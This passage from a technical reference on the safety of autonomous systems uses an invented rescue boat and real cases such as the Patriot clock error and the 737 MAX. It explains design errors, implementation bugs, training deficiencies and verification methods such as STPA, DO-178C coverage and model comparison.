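Both accidents could involve design errors. A lock that made the boat ignore throttle commands while under tow would have protected it from a mistaken command. The lack of such a lock was a missing requirement if the designers never asked for one, and an implementation bug if they did but the software lacked it. In the collision, the moving boat may have failed to detect the stalled one, or may have had no instruction to avoid it. It may also have been under remote control, which its type supports. The published reports don't give enough detail to tell which of these happened.

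### STPA on the rescue boat

Engineers can look for design errors before an accident by starting from the harm they want to prevent. System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), the method in Thomas's slides, treats safety as a control problem. Engineers use it to identify which commands could be unsafe and why a person or machine might give them even if nothing has broken.

The analysis starts with losses, the outcomes that nobody will accept. For the rescue boat, these include someone being hurt and a swimmer being left in the water. The next step is to list the hazards that can lead to them. One hazard is that the boat is moving towards a person and can't stop at least 6 metres short. Engineers can turn this into a limit on speed v at distance d, with a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared and no delay:

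v ≤ √(2 × 1.5 × (d − 6))

The limit is 12 metres per second at 54 metres, and 6.5 at 20 metres.

Next, the engineers draw the control structure, a diagram of who commands whom and what information comes back. The operator sends the boat's software a search area and commands such as "stop" and "resume", and receives video and alerts. The software sends commands to the engine and rudder, and receives camera frames and speed measurements. The helicopter crew can talk to the operator by radio but has no direct link to the boat. The diagram shows a weakness, because the crew may have the best view of the swimmer but can stop the boat only by asking the operator.

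The engineers then consider each command and ask in which situations it would be unsafe. STPA uses four standard cases.

| Case | Software commands the boat to brake | Operator commands the boat to resume searching |
|---|---|---|
| Not given | A person is ahead | Another swimmer is still missing |
| Given | A ship close behind can't avoid a stopped boat | A swimmer is holding on to the hull |
| Too early, too late or in the wrong order | At full speed, braking starts more than 3 seconds after detection at 90 metres | The helicopter crew hasn't raised its cable yet |
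| Stopped too soon or applied too long | The boat stops braking while still moving towards a swimmer | Does not apply to a single button press |

Finally, they work out causal scenarios, which explain how each unsafe command could come about. For example, the software could stop braking too soon if the camera can't detect anything within 10 metres of the bow and the specification requires the software to delete any object it hasn't detected for one second. The deletion rule is meant to keep the boat from continuing to brake for waves misidentified as people. In this scenario, the boat brakes correctly and is moving at 3.5 metres per second when the swimmer disappears below the camera's view. One second later, the boat is 7 metres from the swimmer and moving at 2 metres per second. The software deletes the swimmer, returns to search mode and accelerates.

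The camera, the code and the engine all work as specified in this scenario, so no component test would reveal the design error. The remedy is a new requirement that the software remember a person's last position until a sensor or a team member confirms that the person is somewhere else.

STPA gives no probability for any of these scenarios and can't prove that the list is complete. Analysts who don't know that the camera has a blind zone will probably miss this scenario.

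### Teams that share control

Standard STPA examines one control action at a time, although the analyst can include what others are doing as context. This becomes awkward when several parties share a task, because two control actions that are each reasonable alone can be dangerous together. In doctoral work at MIT, Andrew Kopeikin extended the method to such teams by having the analyst look for unsafe combinations of control actions.

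| | Helicopter crew lowers the cable | Helicopter crew holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Boat moves in | Boat may hit the cable or the rescuer on it | Boat picks up the swimmer |
| Boat holds back | Helicopter picks up the swimmer | Nobody picks up the swimmer |

In the bottom right case, the boat and the helicopter crew may each hold back out of caution. The causal scenarios should then cover why the team members' actions didn't fit together. For example, the helicopter crew may think the boat has the job, or the operator may have handed the job over without hearing a reply. Such mismatches are more likely when authority changes during a mission or a team member joins late.

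The number of combinations of actions doubles with every yes-or-no action added, and order and timing increase it further. Analysts therefore have to group similar combinations, and a careless grouping could hide a dangerous one.

### Hazards without a malfunction

ISO 21448, an international standard for road vehicles published in 2022, covers hazards that arise without a malfunction. It complements ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. An analysis limited to malfunctions would miss a design error such as a boat deleting its record of a swimmer after one second.

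ISO 21448 addresses two kinds of functional insufficiency. The specification can be insufficient, as with the rule for deleting unseen objects, or the performance can be, as when the swimmer detector can't cope with low sun on the water. A triggering condition, here the low sun, turns the insufficiency into dangerous behaviour. The standard also covers misuse that engineers could reasonably foresee, such as an operator no longer watching because the boat has never missed anyone. Poor performance can come from deficient training of the model, so the standard covers more than design errors.

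Engineers can sort scenarios by whether they are hazardous and whether they are already known. They can deal with a known hazardous scenario by changing the design or by excluding it from the operating conditions, such as by keeping an autonomous boat in port when the sun is low. They search for unknown hazardous scenarios with varied tests and data from use. Nobody can directly measure how many of these are left, so the argument that few remain depends on how well the engineers searched.

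Some accidents involve both a component fault and a design error. The 737 MAX crashes began with faulty sensor readings, but Boeing's assumptions about pilots would have been mistaken even if the sensors had worked. ISO 21448 applies to road vehicles, but a boat builder could use its ideas.

### A formal model that includes the pilot

STPA relies on people to think of the dangerous situations, whereas a model checker searches a mathematical model for a sequence of events that violates a stated property. *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues, 2021) applies model checking to an air taxi with a human pilot and a software copilot that follows hand-written rules and does not learn.

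In one of the two situations studied, tall buildings disturb the satellite positioning, and the copilot detects that its readings differ from those of two other sensors. The copilot tells the pilot, who can agree or disagree that the satellite sensor is unreliable. In the other situation, a damaged vehicle blocks the landing pad, so the pilot aborts the landing and the copilot proposes other places to land.

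The researchers wrote down what the copilot guarantees and what they expected of the pilot, such as answering every alert about an unreliable sensor. They used a tool to prove properties of the whole team from these guarantees, including that the aircraft doesn't change sensors if the pilot disagrees with the copilot. They then translated the copilot's rules into the language of a second tool and ran 50 checks on them. They also flew the scenarios in a simulator.

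This work uncovered nine errors, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues classify as five in the copilot's design, two in the translation, one in the copilot's requirements and one in their requirements for the pilot. However, at least one of the five "design errors" was an implementation bug, because the requirements said the copilot must check that the sensor it was switching to was reliable, and the code didn't do this. The clearest design errors were the two in the requirements. One was a mistake in the order of operations in the formula for choosing a sensor, and the other let the pilot choose a landing site one time step too late.

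The method found fewer errors in the specification than departures from it. It can find a design error only if someone has written down a property that the design violates. The proofs can also be misleading. A wrongly declared variable once caused properties to be proved when they should have failed, so it is worth including some properties known to be false.

The largest gap is the assumption that the pilot answers every alert on time. The proof of the team properties depends on it, and late or missing answers were left to future work. Boeing made a similar assumption about MCAS, and a proof based on it would not have covered what happened on the two flights that crashed.

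### Analysing interactions early

*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, December 2025) describes a method for use before a system is built. ("Left shifting" means moving work to an earlier point in a project.) Analysts draw the activities of people and machines in parallel lanes and mark every point where information or a command crosses from one lane to another. They compare each crossing with a general list of possible failures, adapt the list to the application, and trace the causes and effects of each failure.

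Some questions on the list are about whether the operator uses the output as the designer intended, misuses it or ignores it. Others are about the machine, including whether its answers are accurate, whether a small change in the input changes the answer a lot, and whether it reports its uncertainty.

Suppose the rescue boat recommends which side to approach a swimmer from, and switches between left and right with every small shift in the swimmer's estimated drift. Each recommendation may be correct at the time, but an operator who sees it change every second may stop reading the recommendations or accept one without understanding it. The designers could make the boat keep its recommendation unless switching sides would save at least ten seconds. This change is much easier to make while the screen is still a drawing than after operators have trained on the finished version.

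Larwood and colleagues demonstrate the method only on an invented air traffic control system. They don't report whether it finds problems that an ordinary STPA would miss, or whether two teams of analysts using it would find the same problems. They intend the method to complement established safety and human factors methods.

### When operators come in last

Even a good analysis helps little if it arrives after the design is fixed. *Machine Failing*, an article in the Texas National Security Review, argues that this is a common cause of military accidents. Armed forces often buy software through a "waterfall" process, in which contractors write the requirements, then design, build and test, and operators comment near the end. As a result, confusing interfaces remain, nobody learns how operators will use the system, and known problems are too expensive to fix. According to one study of military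 aviation mishaps cited in the article, 70 to 90 percent of safety-relevant decisions are made in the concept stage.

In 1988, the US warship Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Its Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending. Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served in combat on ships with earlier systems, had argued in the 1970s for a display of how fast an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis lacked this display, so operators had to compare altitudes from different moments. Jaffe recalls that the Navy discussed the software requirements with the contractor in one meeting of a few hours.

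The second case is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down a British and an American aircraft in Iraq in 2003, killing three people. The system had already had trouble telling friend from foe in training exercises, and a Pentagon task force was puzzled that nobody had fixed this properly. This is better evidence of a locked-in problem than the Vincennes case, because the users knew about the weakness before the shootdowns.

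The argument has limits. Jaffe gave his account from memory long after the event, although a government audit with interviews from before the shootdown also criticised how the Navy had tested Aegis. A rare coincidence may also have misled the Vincennes crew. By one account, Aegis gave the airliner a new track number, and its old number then belonged to a US aircraft that was coming in to land. *Machine Failing* argues that the system should have alerted the operators to the change, which would make this another interface that failed to show what the machine was doing. One of the Patriot shootdowns may have involved false missile tracks from overlapping radars, which would have been hard for developers to foresee.

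All four of the article's cases are American, and three are accidents. The article leaves out systems that contractors built the same way and that never killed anyone, so it can't show how much the process raises the risk. The fourth case, the 2021 evacuation of Kabul, involved software that the Air Force had developed in short cycles with user feedback. One favourable case isn't enough to separate the effect of the development process from the effects of other differences.

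The 737 MAX shows that involving operators early is not enough by itself to catch design errors. Pilots tried out MCAS failures in a simulator during development, but Boeing's tests left out the alarms that a false sensor reading would set off. Operators are more likely to expose a design error if they face the fault without being told in advance, with every alarm it would cause, while the designers can still change the specification.

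## Implementation bugs

An implementation bug is a departure from the design or, in a learned component, from the trained model. The missing alert on the Boeing 737 MAX is a clear case because Boeing's written requirements called for an alert on every aircraft when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. The display software tied this alert to an optional gauge, so pilots got it only if their airline had bought the gauge. Boeing said in 2019 that its engineers had noticed the mismatch in 2017, within months of the first deliveries. Indonesian investigators listed the missing alert among the nine factors that contributed to the Lion Air crash.

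If nobody wrote down or agreed what the software should do, it can be impossible to say whether strange behaviour is a bug.

### Common forms

All of these can occur in software without any machine learning. The examples again use the invented rescue boat.

- Units: the design limits the boat to 6 knots (about 3 metres per second) near a swimmer. One program writes the number 6 and another reads it as metres per second, so the boat needs 12 metres to stop instead of 3. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 after ground software supplied thruster data in pound-force seconds when the specification called for newton-seconds.
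- Coordinate frames: the camera software reports a swimmer 10 degrees left of the bow while the boat is heading due east, so the swimmer's compass bearing is 80 degrees. A planner that mistakes the camera's figure for a compass bearing will look at 350 degrees, almost due north. If the boat happens to be heading north, the two figures agree, and a test on that heading reveals nothing.
- Timing: the design gives the detector 0.1 seconds per frame, but a frame full of whitecaps takes 0.4. At 12 metres per second, the boat is then 4.8 metres closer to the swimmer than the planner's figure indicates.
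- Concurrency: one program updates the swimmer's distance and then the bearing, while another reads both. A read that falls between the two updates combines a new distance with an old bearing. If the gap lasts a millionth of a second, and both programs run ten times a second at unrelated moments, this happens about once every three hours. A ten-minute test has a 6% chance of including it.
- Configuration data: a technician copies the settings file from another boat. The file gives a braking rate of 1.5 metres per second squared, but this boat only manages 1.2, so it stops in 60 metres instead of 48. Every line of code is correct.

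Arithmetic bugs include rounding errors, which can be harmless for hours and then matter a great deal, as they did at Dhahran.

### Bugs in the deployed model

Engineers usually train a model on large computers and then transfer it to a smaller computer on the vehicle. The transfer can change what the model computes, even when the training was good.

This happens in preprocessing, for example. Before a frame reaches the model, software resizes it and rescales its pixel values, and the boat's version of that software may differ from the version used in training. Suppose the training software listed each pixel's colours as red, green, blue and the boat's lists them as blue, green, red. An orange life jacket (255, 128, 0) then reaches the model as (0, 128, 255), a shade of blue, and the model's output doesn't reveal the error.

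Compression can also introduce errors. To make a model smaller and faster, engineers often store each parameter as one of about 250 evenly spaced values instead of a precise decimal. If the parameters in a group run from −1.27 to 1.27, the values can be 0.01 apart, and a parameter of 0.043 becomes 0.04. But if a single parameter in the group is 12.7, the values have to be 0.1 apart, and 0.043 becomes zero. Many other small parameters in the group can be rounded to zero in the same way.

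The software that runs the model can have faults too. It might return the result for the previous frame, or treat the edges of an image differently than the training software did.

Some difference between the two versions is normal, because even the order in which a processor adds numbers affects rounding. The designers therefore have to state how much difference they will accept, and any larger difference is a bug.

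### The Patriot clock at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot air defence battery at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia failed to track an Iraqi Scud missile. The Scud hit a US Army barracks and killed 28 soldiers. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, traces the failure to the way the battery's computer handled time. (The Patriot shoot-downs of 2003 come up under "Deficient training of the people".)

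After the radar detects a missile, the software uses the missile's speed and the time of the last detection to predict where it will be next. It then processes only the echoes from the range gate, an area around that point. The computer's clock counted tenths of a second, so the software multiplied the count by 0.1 to get seconds. In binary, 0.1 has endless digits, as 1/3 does in decimal, and the computer kept only 24 bits. According to Skeel's *Roundoff Error and the Patriot Missile*, the stored value was 0.1 × (1 − 2⁻²⁰), about one part in a million too small.

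The error per tick was therefore 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰, or about 0.000000095 seconds. The battery had been running for over 100 hours, and 100 hours contain 3,600,000 ticks:

3,600,000 × 0.1 × 2⁻²⁰ = 0.3433 seconds

GAO puts the resulting shift of the range gate at 687 metres, which implies a missile speed of 2,000 metres per second. Elsewhere it gives the Scud's speed as 3,750 miles per hour (1,676 metres per second), which would make the shift 575 metres. Either shift is far more than the system could tolerate, because the system lost track of a Scud once the gate had shifted by half. That took about 20 hours and corresponds to 137 metres in GAO's table.

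Skeel points out that the rounding error doesn't fully explain the miss. The prediction depends on the time between two radar pulses, and if the software converts both times in the same way, the errors almost cancel. Two pulses a second apart would come out a millionth of a second too close together. But when the Army adapted the Patriot to fast ballistic missiles, programmers added a more accurate conversion routine but didn't insert it in all of the half a dozen or so places that needed it. The software then subtracted a less accurate time from a more accurate one, so after 100 hours it would calculate an interval of one second as 1.34 seconds.

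The fault was an implementation bug, since the programmers evidently meant the accurate routine to replace the old one wherever it mattered. The original design also contributed. GAO notes that the Patriot was designed to defend against aircraft flying at up to about Mach 2 and to operate for only a few hours at one location. It was instead used against Scuds flying at Mach 5, and it ran for days in one place.

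The Army nearly fixed the bug in time. On 11 February, it received Israeli data showing that the range gate had shifted by 20 percent after 8 hours. It released corrected software on 16 February. On 21 February, it warned users about "very long run times" but did not specify a number of hours, because officials assumed that nobody ran a battery long enough to lose a target. Restarting the computer took 60 to 90 seconds and reset the clock to zero, so doing so every few hours would have prevented the problem.

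GAO says that the new software arrived in Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack. The Seattle Times' *Patriot Missile's Tragic Failure Might Have Been Averted* (1991), which draws on Army documents, reports that it arrived in Saudi Arabia on 24 February but reached the battery's computer only after the attack. Both accounts can be true if the software spent two days travelling within the country. It is uncertain whether a correct clock would have saved the 28 soldiers because, as Skeel mentions, there were serious doubts about whether Patriots could hit Scuds at all.

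### The YFQ-42A crash

The YFQ-42A is an uncrewed jet that the US company General Atomics builds to fly alongside crewed fighters and take direction from their pilots. On 6 April 2026, one crashed after taking off from a company-owned airport in the California desert. Nobody was hurt, and General Atomics paused test flights, according to its *Statement on YFQ-42A Flight Incident* (2026).

General Atomics and the Air Force reviewed the accident together. *YFQ-42A Returns to Flight Testing* (General Atomics, 2026) attributes it to "an autopilot miscalculation for the weight and center of gravity of the aircraft". An autopilot needs both figures to work out how far to move the control surfaces. If the centre of gravity is farther back than the software assumes, for example, a given movement of the tail surfaces pitches the nose more than intended.

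The crash provides little evidence about machine learning in combat aircraft. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *YFQ-42A Collaborative Combat Aircraft Returns to Flight with Software Fix After Crash* (2026), the autopilot handles basic flight and is separate from the "AI pilot", the mission software that Shield AI and Collins Aerospace are developing. Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap* (2026) describes the autopilot as newly designed for this prototype.

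The public account doesn't establish whether the code or its specification was wrong. A programmer may have coded a correct formula wrongly, or somebody may have entered the wrong weight in a configuration file, and either would be an implementation bug. Alternatively, the specification may have contained a formula that didn't hold for the aircraft as loaded that day, which would be a design error. General Atomics says it changed the software, but a software change can fix any of these. For the 737 MAX, Boeing described what the new software does differently, which was enough to tell a redesign from a bug fix.

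Flights resumed on 20 May, 44 days after the crash, a company spokesman told Defense One (2026). General Atomics announced a production contract on 17 June (Janes, 2026). By the end of November, a YFQ-42A had fired its first air-to-air missile, according to *YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile* (Rogoway, 2026). *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition* (Stassis, 2026) adds that the target was digital. These flights suggest that the repair works, at least for the weights and loads the aircraft has carried since.

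### Bugs in open-source driving software

Companies rarely publish their bugs, so researchers have studied self-driving software whose code and repair history are public. In *A Comprehensive Study of Autonomous Vehicle Bugs*, Garcia, Feng and colleagues (2020) examined two such systems, Baidu's Apollo and the Autoware Foundation's Autoware, up to mid-2019. They collected 16,851 commits (recorded changes to the code) and searched the accepted change requests for words such as "fix" and "defect". Two researchers independently labelled each of the 766 matching requests. The team identified 499 bugs, 243 in Apollo and 256 in Autoware, and sorted them into 13 root causes, 20 symptoms and 18 affected components.

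A similar study of OpenPilot, an open-source driver assistance system, found 235 bugs in five categories, only one of which concerned the driving model itself. *A Survey on Automated Driving System Testing* (2022) reports that 31% of the bugs concerned the interface with different car models and 26% concerned planning and control.

*A Comprehensive Study of Bug-Fix Patterns in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Chen, Huai and colleagues, 2025) covers Apollo and Autoware again, using data up to November 2023. It labels 1,331 fixes by what the developers changed. One fix could get several labels, so the percentages below are shares of all labels.

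| What the fix changed | Apollo | Autoware | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path planning | 9.2% | 27.3% | 22.9% |
| Flow of data through the program | 11.2% | 14.4% | 13.6% |
| Configuration and environment | 7.2% | 7.4% | 7.3% |
| Integration of modules | 12.4% | 4.6% | 6.5% |
| Interpretation of sensor data | 2.0% | 2.4% | 2.3% |
| Concurrency | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0.3% |

One of their example bugs needed only a one-line fix. A program received signals from the car's own perception and from an external source. It was supposed to delete perception data that were too old, but it deleted the external signals and kept the old perception data.

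These studies use "bug" more broadly than this reference does, including mistakes in manuals and code comments. Chen and colleagues also trace about two thirds of the fixes to flawed algorithms. Some of those algorithms may have worked as designed, which would make the flaws design errors. Open projects often have no detailed specification that could show what the designers intended.

The counts also include only bugs that somebody found and fixed. Concurrency bugs may make up 0.3% because they are rare or because they are hard to catch. Chen and colleagues included only fixes that changed a single file, which probably leaves out some of the worst integration problems. The share for sensor data doesn't show that perception is reliable, because developers may retrain a poor detector, and retraining may not appear as a bug fix in the code. The studies are useful mainly as a reminder of how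 much ordinary software surrounds the learned parts.

### DO-178C

Civil aviation has a mature method for keeping bugs out of software. DO-178C, which the US standards body RTCA published in 2011, sets objectives for planning, writing and checking the software on board an aircraft. The number of objectives that apply depends on how much harm a software failure could cause.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Code that tests must exercise |
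|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 71 | As for B, plus modified condition/decision coverage |
| B | Hazardous | 69 | As for C, plus both outcomes of every decision |
| C | Major | 62 | Every statement |
| D | Minor | 26 | No requirement |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | No requirement |

Engineers link every requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. They write the tests from the requirements, then measure structural coverage, the share of the code that the tests ran. If some code was not run, it may mean that a test is missing or that the program contains code no requirement calls for.

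The software level under DO-178C depends on the hazard assessment, so a mistake in the assessment can lead to the wrong level. Boeing rated an unwanted MCAS activation as "major", which by itself would call for Level C. Even perfect compliance at Level A, the strictest level, does not remove design errors. Boat builders and armed forces don't have to follow DO-178C, but they can use its methods.

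### A braking rule in four tests

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) requires tests which show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. Suppose the rescue boat should brake if the camera detects a person and the radar shows something within 60 metres, or if the operator orders a stop. These three conditions have eight possible combinations, but four tests are enough to achieve MC/DC.

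| Test | Person detected | Object within 60 m | Operator orders stop | Boat should brake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in whether the camera detects a person, tests 1 and 3 only in distance, and tests 3 and 4 only in the operator's order. The outcome changes within each pair. A decision with ten conditions has 1,024 combinations, but often needs only 11 tests.

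Suppose a programmer types "or" instead of "and", so that the boat brakes if there is a person or a nearby object. Running only Test 1 executes the braking statement, and the boat passes. Adding a test in which all three answers are "no" covers both outcomes of the decision, and the boat still passes. Test 2 exposes the bug, because the boat brakes for a floating log.

Coverage is much less effective at revealing missing code. If the programmer forgets the operator's order, tests 1 to 3 still achieve full MC/DC on the remaining code, and only someone who reads the requirement will think of test 4. The Patriot program had this kind of bug, because it lacked some calls to the accurate routine. Its tests could probably have executed every line of the conversion code within minutes of starting the computer, long before the drift mattered.

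A test can also execute a line without checking its result. A test with old perception data would have run the faulty line in the example from Chen and colleagues, but it would have caught the bug only if it checked which signals were left. To measure how well their tests catch bugs, engineers can insert bugs on purpose and count how many make a test fail, a technique called mutation testing. Zampetti et al. (2022) warn in *Empirical characterization of software bugs* that inserted bugs don't always resemble real ones. They built on Garcia and colleagues' classification to describe the bugs in software that controls physical machines.

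### Full coverage with the wrong weights

Structural coverage is almost no help in checking whether a model's learned parameters, or weights, are right. The code that runs a neural network mostly multiplies numbers, adds them up and compares the sums with zero, and it executes the same few lines whatever the weights are.

A simple swimmer detector might use only two measurements, an object's brightness and how orange it is. It calculates the score w₁ × brightness + w₂ × orange − 0.5 and reports a person if the score is above zero. Good weights are w₁ = −1 and w₂ = 3. A second copy of the detector has these weights swapped by mistake.

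| Scene | Brightness | Orange | Score with weights −1, 3 | Score with weights 3, −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer in sunlight | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.5 (person) | 1.3 (person) |
| Dark water | 0.1 | 0 | −0.6 (nobody) | −0.2 (nobody) |
| Swimmer in shade | 0.1 | 0.6 | 1.2 (person) | −0.8 (nobody) |

Tests on the first two scenes execute every statement and produce both outcomes of the only decision. Because that decision has a single condition, the tests also achieve full MC/DC. Both copies pass with 100% coverage, but one of them will miss a swimmer in the shade. Coverage is no more informative for a real detector, which has millions of weights instead of two.

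DO-178C relies on engineers being able to trace each piece of software to a requirement, but they can't do this for the individual weights of a neural network. "Learning assurance" is meant to fill this gap (see "Deficient training of the model").

### Static analysis and proof

Static analysis tools examine code without running it. Suppose the boat's software divides by a braking rate from a configuration file, and the rate can be any number from 0 to 3. A tool can warn that the program might divide by zero, even if no test has used a zero. Similar tools check for numbers too large for their storage and for data that two programs change at the same time. Some programming languages also let engineers attach units to numbers, so that a program that mixes up knots and metres per second won't compile.

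The most thorough analysers cover every possible input for the kinds of bug they check for, but they also raise false alarms about situations that can't occur. They have no information about the program's purpose. Code that deletes the wrong list of signals is still legal, and an ordinary analyser would probably accept it.

A proof can go further by showing mathematically that the code has a stated property for all inputs that satisfy stated assumptions. A supplement to DO-178C lets developers use proof in place of some tests. For the Patriot, the property might have been that the range gate never shifts by 137 metres or more. With the mixed-up conversions, the shift after t seconds against a missile flying at 2,000 metres per second is 2,000 × t × 2⁻²⁰ metres. This stays below 137 only if t is less than about 72,000 seconds, or 20 hours. The proof would therefore have failed unless somebody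 wrote down a limit on running time, which the Army's warning of 21 February didn't include.

A proof about a program's source code doesn't cover a faulty compiler, damaged hardware or a wrong number in a configuration file unless engineers extend the proof to include them.

### Comparing the deployed model with the trained one

The most direct way to check for bugs introduced between training and deployment is to run both versions of the model on identical inputs and compare the outputs. The reference is the trained model running on the training computer. The deployed model should run on the boat's computer, with the software it will use at sea.

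Both versions should start from the raw camera frames. If engineers feed both with frames that the training software has already prepared, the test skips the boat's preprocessing, and the blue life jacket goes unnoticed. When the outputs differ, engineers can compare the intermediate results step by step to find where they first diverge.

Engineers should compare the original and deployed versions of the model frame by frame and not rely on overall accuracy. Suppose each version misses 100 of 5,000 swimmers, so both score 98%. The deployed version could still behave noticeably differently, missing 60 swimmers whom the original detected and detecting 60 whom the original missed. Those 60 new misses could all be swimmers in fog.

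If the two versions agree on all 10,000 randomly chosen frames, engineers can be 95% confident that they disagree on fewer than about 3 in 10,000 frames of the same kind. At ten frames a second, a rate that low could still mean ten disagreements an hour. The sample should therefore include many difficult frames, especially those where the trained model's output is close to the threshold for reporting a person, since a small change there can reverse the result.

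The comparison needs no labels, so engineers can run it on every frame they have. But without labels, it can't show whether the trained model was right. If that model gives a swimmer covered in foam a score of 0.02, a perfect copy will too.

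## Deficient training of the model

Suppose a boat's detector gives a swimmer covered in foam a score of 0.02. If its engineers meant it to detect such swimmers, the model has a training deficiency, because the function it learned is wrong on an input within the operating conditions (the stated range of environments and situations in which people may use the boat). If those conditions exclude breaking waves, the mistake was sending the boat out in them. If the trained model gives the swimmer 0.9 but the copy on the boat gives 0.02, the boat has an implementation bug.

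### Six causes

Missing data is the easiest cause to understand. Engineers who need pictures of swimmers film volunteers, who mostly float face up in daylight because few people would agree to float face down in the dark. The model then learns little about the people who most need rescuing. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) mentions a model for detecting acute kidney failure whose training data came mostly (93.6%) from male patients.

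Wrong labels train the model to give wrong answers. If someone overlooks a swimmer in a dark frame and labels the frame "nobody", training lowers the model's score for similar swimmers. *Interdependence Analysis for Artificial Intelligence System Safety* (Nagy and Miller, 2021) describes a weapon that uses radar images to recognise a turning point on its route. If somebody labels the point's elevation as 1,500 feet instead of 1,500 metres, the ground is more than a kilometre higher than the label indicates, and the weapon will probably fly into it. The labelling procedure also affects accuracy. In a study that Hawkins and colleagues cite, a model made 30% fewer errors when three retinal specialists resolved their disagreements than when the same three took a majority vote.

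A misleading correlation is a pattern that holds in the data but not in use. Suppose the film crew kept a safety boat near every volunteer. A model can then achieve a low loss by detecting safety boats, and it will pass a test on other frames from the same shoot. Engineers can check for this by editing the boat out of some frames and seeing whether the score drops.

Distribution shift is a difference between the inputs a model was trained on and those it receives in use. A change of camera or location can cause it. For example, a detector trained on summer footage from the Mediterranean may do badly in the North Sea in winter, where the water is grey and people fall in wearing dark coats. This is a training deficiency only if the specified operating conditions include the North Sea in winter; otherwise, the error lies with whoever moved the boat there.

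A badly chosen objective makes training improve the wrong thing. The average loss gives a missed swimmer 20 metres ahead of the bow the same weight as one 300 metres off to the side. Training therefore favours a model with one extra miss near the bow over a model with two extra misses far away.

The last cause is confidence that doesn't match accuracy. If the model's output p really is the probability that a person is ahead, the boat should brake whenever

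p × (harm of a miss) > (1 − p) × (harm of a needless stop)

If missing a swimmer is 99 times as harmful as braking needlessly, the boat should brake whenever the probability that a swimmer is present exceeds 0.01. It would then brake even for the swimmer covered in foam, but also for many waves. This threshold fails if the model's probabilities are too low. For example, if the model outputs 0.002 for each of 1,000 foggy frames and 50 of them show a swimmer, the true probability is 5%, so the boat should brake for all of them but brakes for none. Engineers can detect this error by grouping test frames by the model's output and comparing that output with the fraction of frames in each group that show a swimmer.

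### Perception, planning and policies

The same causes produce different mistakes depending on what the model does. The table gives examples for three learned components of the boat.

| Cause | Swimmer detector | Predictor of a swimmer's drift | Policy for approaching a swimmer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing data | No face-down swimmers at night | No records from river mouths | No second swimmer in the simulator |
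| Wrong labels | Swimmer marked "nobody" | Positions logged a minute late | Simulator counts a failed pick-up as a success |
| Misleading correlation | Safety boat beside every swimmer | Wind and current always in the same direction | Simulated swimmers always wave |
| Distribution shift | New camera | Stronger tides | Real boat brakes less sharply than the simulated one |
| Badly chosen objective | Distant and nearby misses count alike | Errors towards rocks and open sea count alike | Too few points lost for speed near people |
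| Misplaced confidence | Score of 0.002 when the true chance is 5% | Swimmer is outside the "95%" search area half the time | Strong preference for one side in an unfamiliar situation |

Perception is the easiest of these to test, because each frame has a right answer. A drift prediction also has one, but testers can check it only minutes later, and only if somebody finds the swimmer. A policy often has no single right action, since approaching from either the left or the right may work.

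A policy's mistakes affect its later inputs. If a policy takes a bad action in 1% of its decisions, it has a 63% chance of at least one bad action in 100 decisions. A bad turn can put an autonomous boat somewhere it never went in training, where the next action is more likely to be bad. This doesn't happen when a detector is tested on recorded frames, because its errors don't change the next frame.

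A policy can also fail because the reward is slightly wrong. Suppose the boat gets 100 points for reaching the swimmer, loses 1 point per second, and loses 8 points for passing within 20 metres at high speed. If a fast approach saves 10 seconds, it earns 2 points more than a slow one, and training will favour it. This is a training deficiency if the specification calls for slow approaches, and a design error if it doesn't.

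### Planners built on foundation models

Some robots now use foundation models, which engineers train on broad data and then reuse for many tasks. *Foundation Models for Autonomous Space Robotics* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several ways of connecting such a model to a robot. A large language model can select a complete skill, such as "approach from the left", write a short program that calls perception and control routines, or issue a series of small motion commands. A vision-language-action model instead learns from robot data to turn camera images and a written instruction directly into actions.

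A list of permitted skills is easier to check than a vision-language-action model, because engineers can test each skill separately and reject a choice before the boat moves. A vision-language-action model combines perception, planning and control, which makes it harder to find the cause of a wrong turn. Delay also matters more if the foundation model issues every small command. If each command takes half a second, a boat at 12 metres per second travels 6 metres before it can respond.

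These models' training data includes a great deal of text about rescues, but probably few recordings of this boat in waves. The project's engineers usually didn't choose the original training data, so they can't easily check it for gaps. Wang and colleagues find that studies on Earth have established the benefits of particular kinds of pretraining, but that transfer to conditions in space has not been tested enough. A robot arm on a free-floating spacecraft moves differently from one bolted to a floor, even if their joints turn by the same amount, because the spacecraft turns in reaction to the arm.

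A language model that plans step by step also needs feedback on whether the last step worked. Wang and colleagues discuss a system called Inner Monologue, in which this feedback improves recovery from failed steps, but errors in the component that detects success can lead to wrong plans. On the rescue boat, that component might report "swimmer aboard" when only an empty life jacket is on deck. Given that report, the planner would reasonably send the boat home, even though the swimmer is not aboard.

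### A miss rate of 1.04% that is really 2.95%

Suppose the swimmer detector misses 1% of ordinary swimmers and 40% of those who float face down at night. If face-down swimmers at night make up 0.1% of the test set, the measured miss rate is

0.999 × 1% + 0.001 × 40% = 1.04%

But if they make up 5% of the people the boat has to find, the true miss rate is

0.95 × 1% + 0.05 × 40% = 2.95%

Out of 10,000 swimmers, the boat would miss 295 instead of 104, and 200 of the 295 would be floating face down in the dark, unable to wave or shout.

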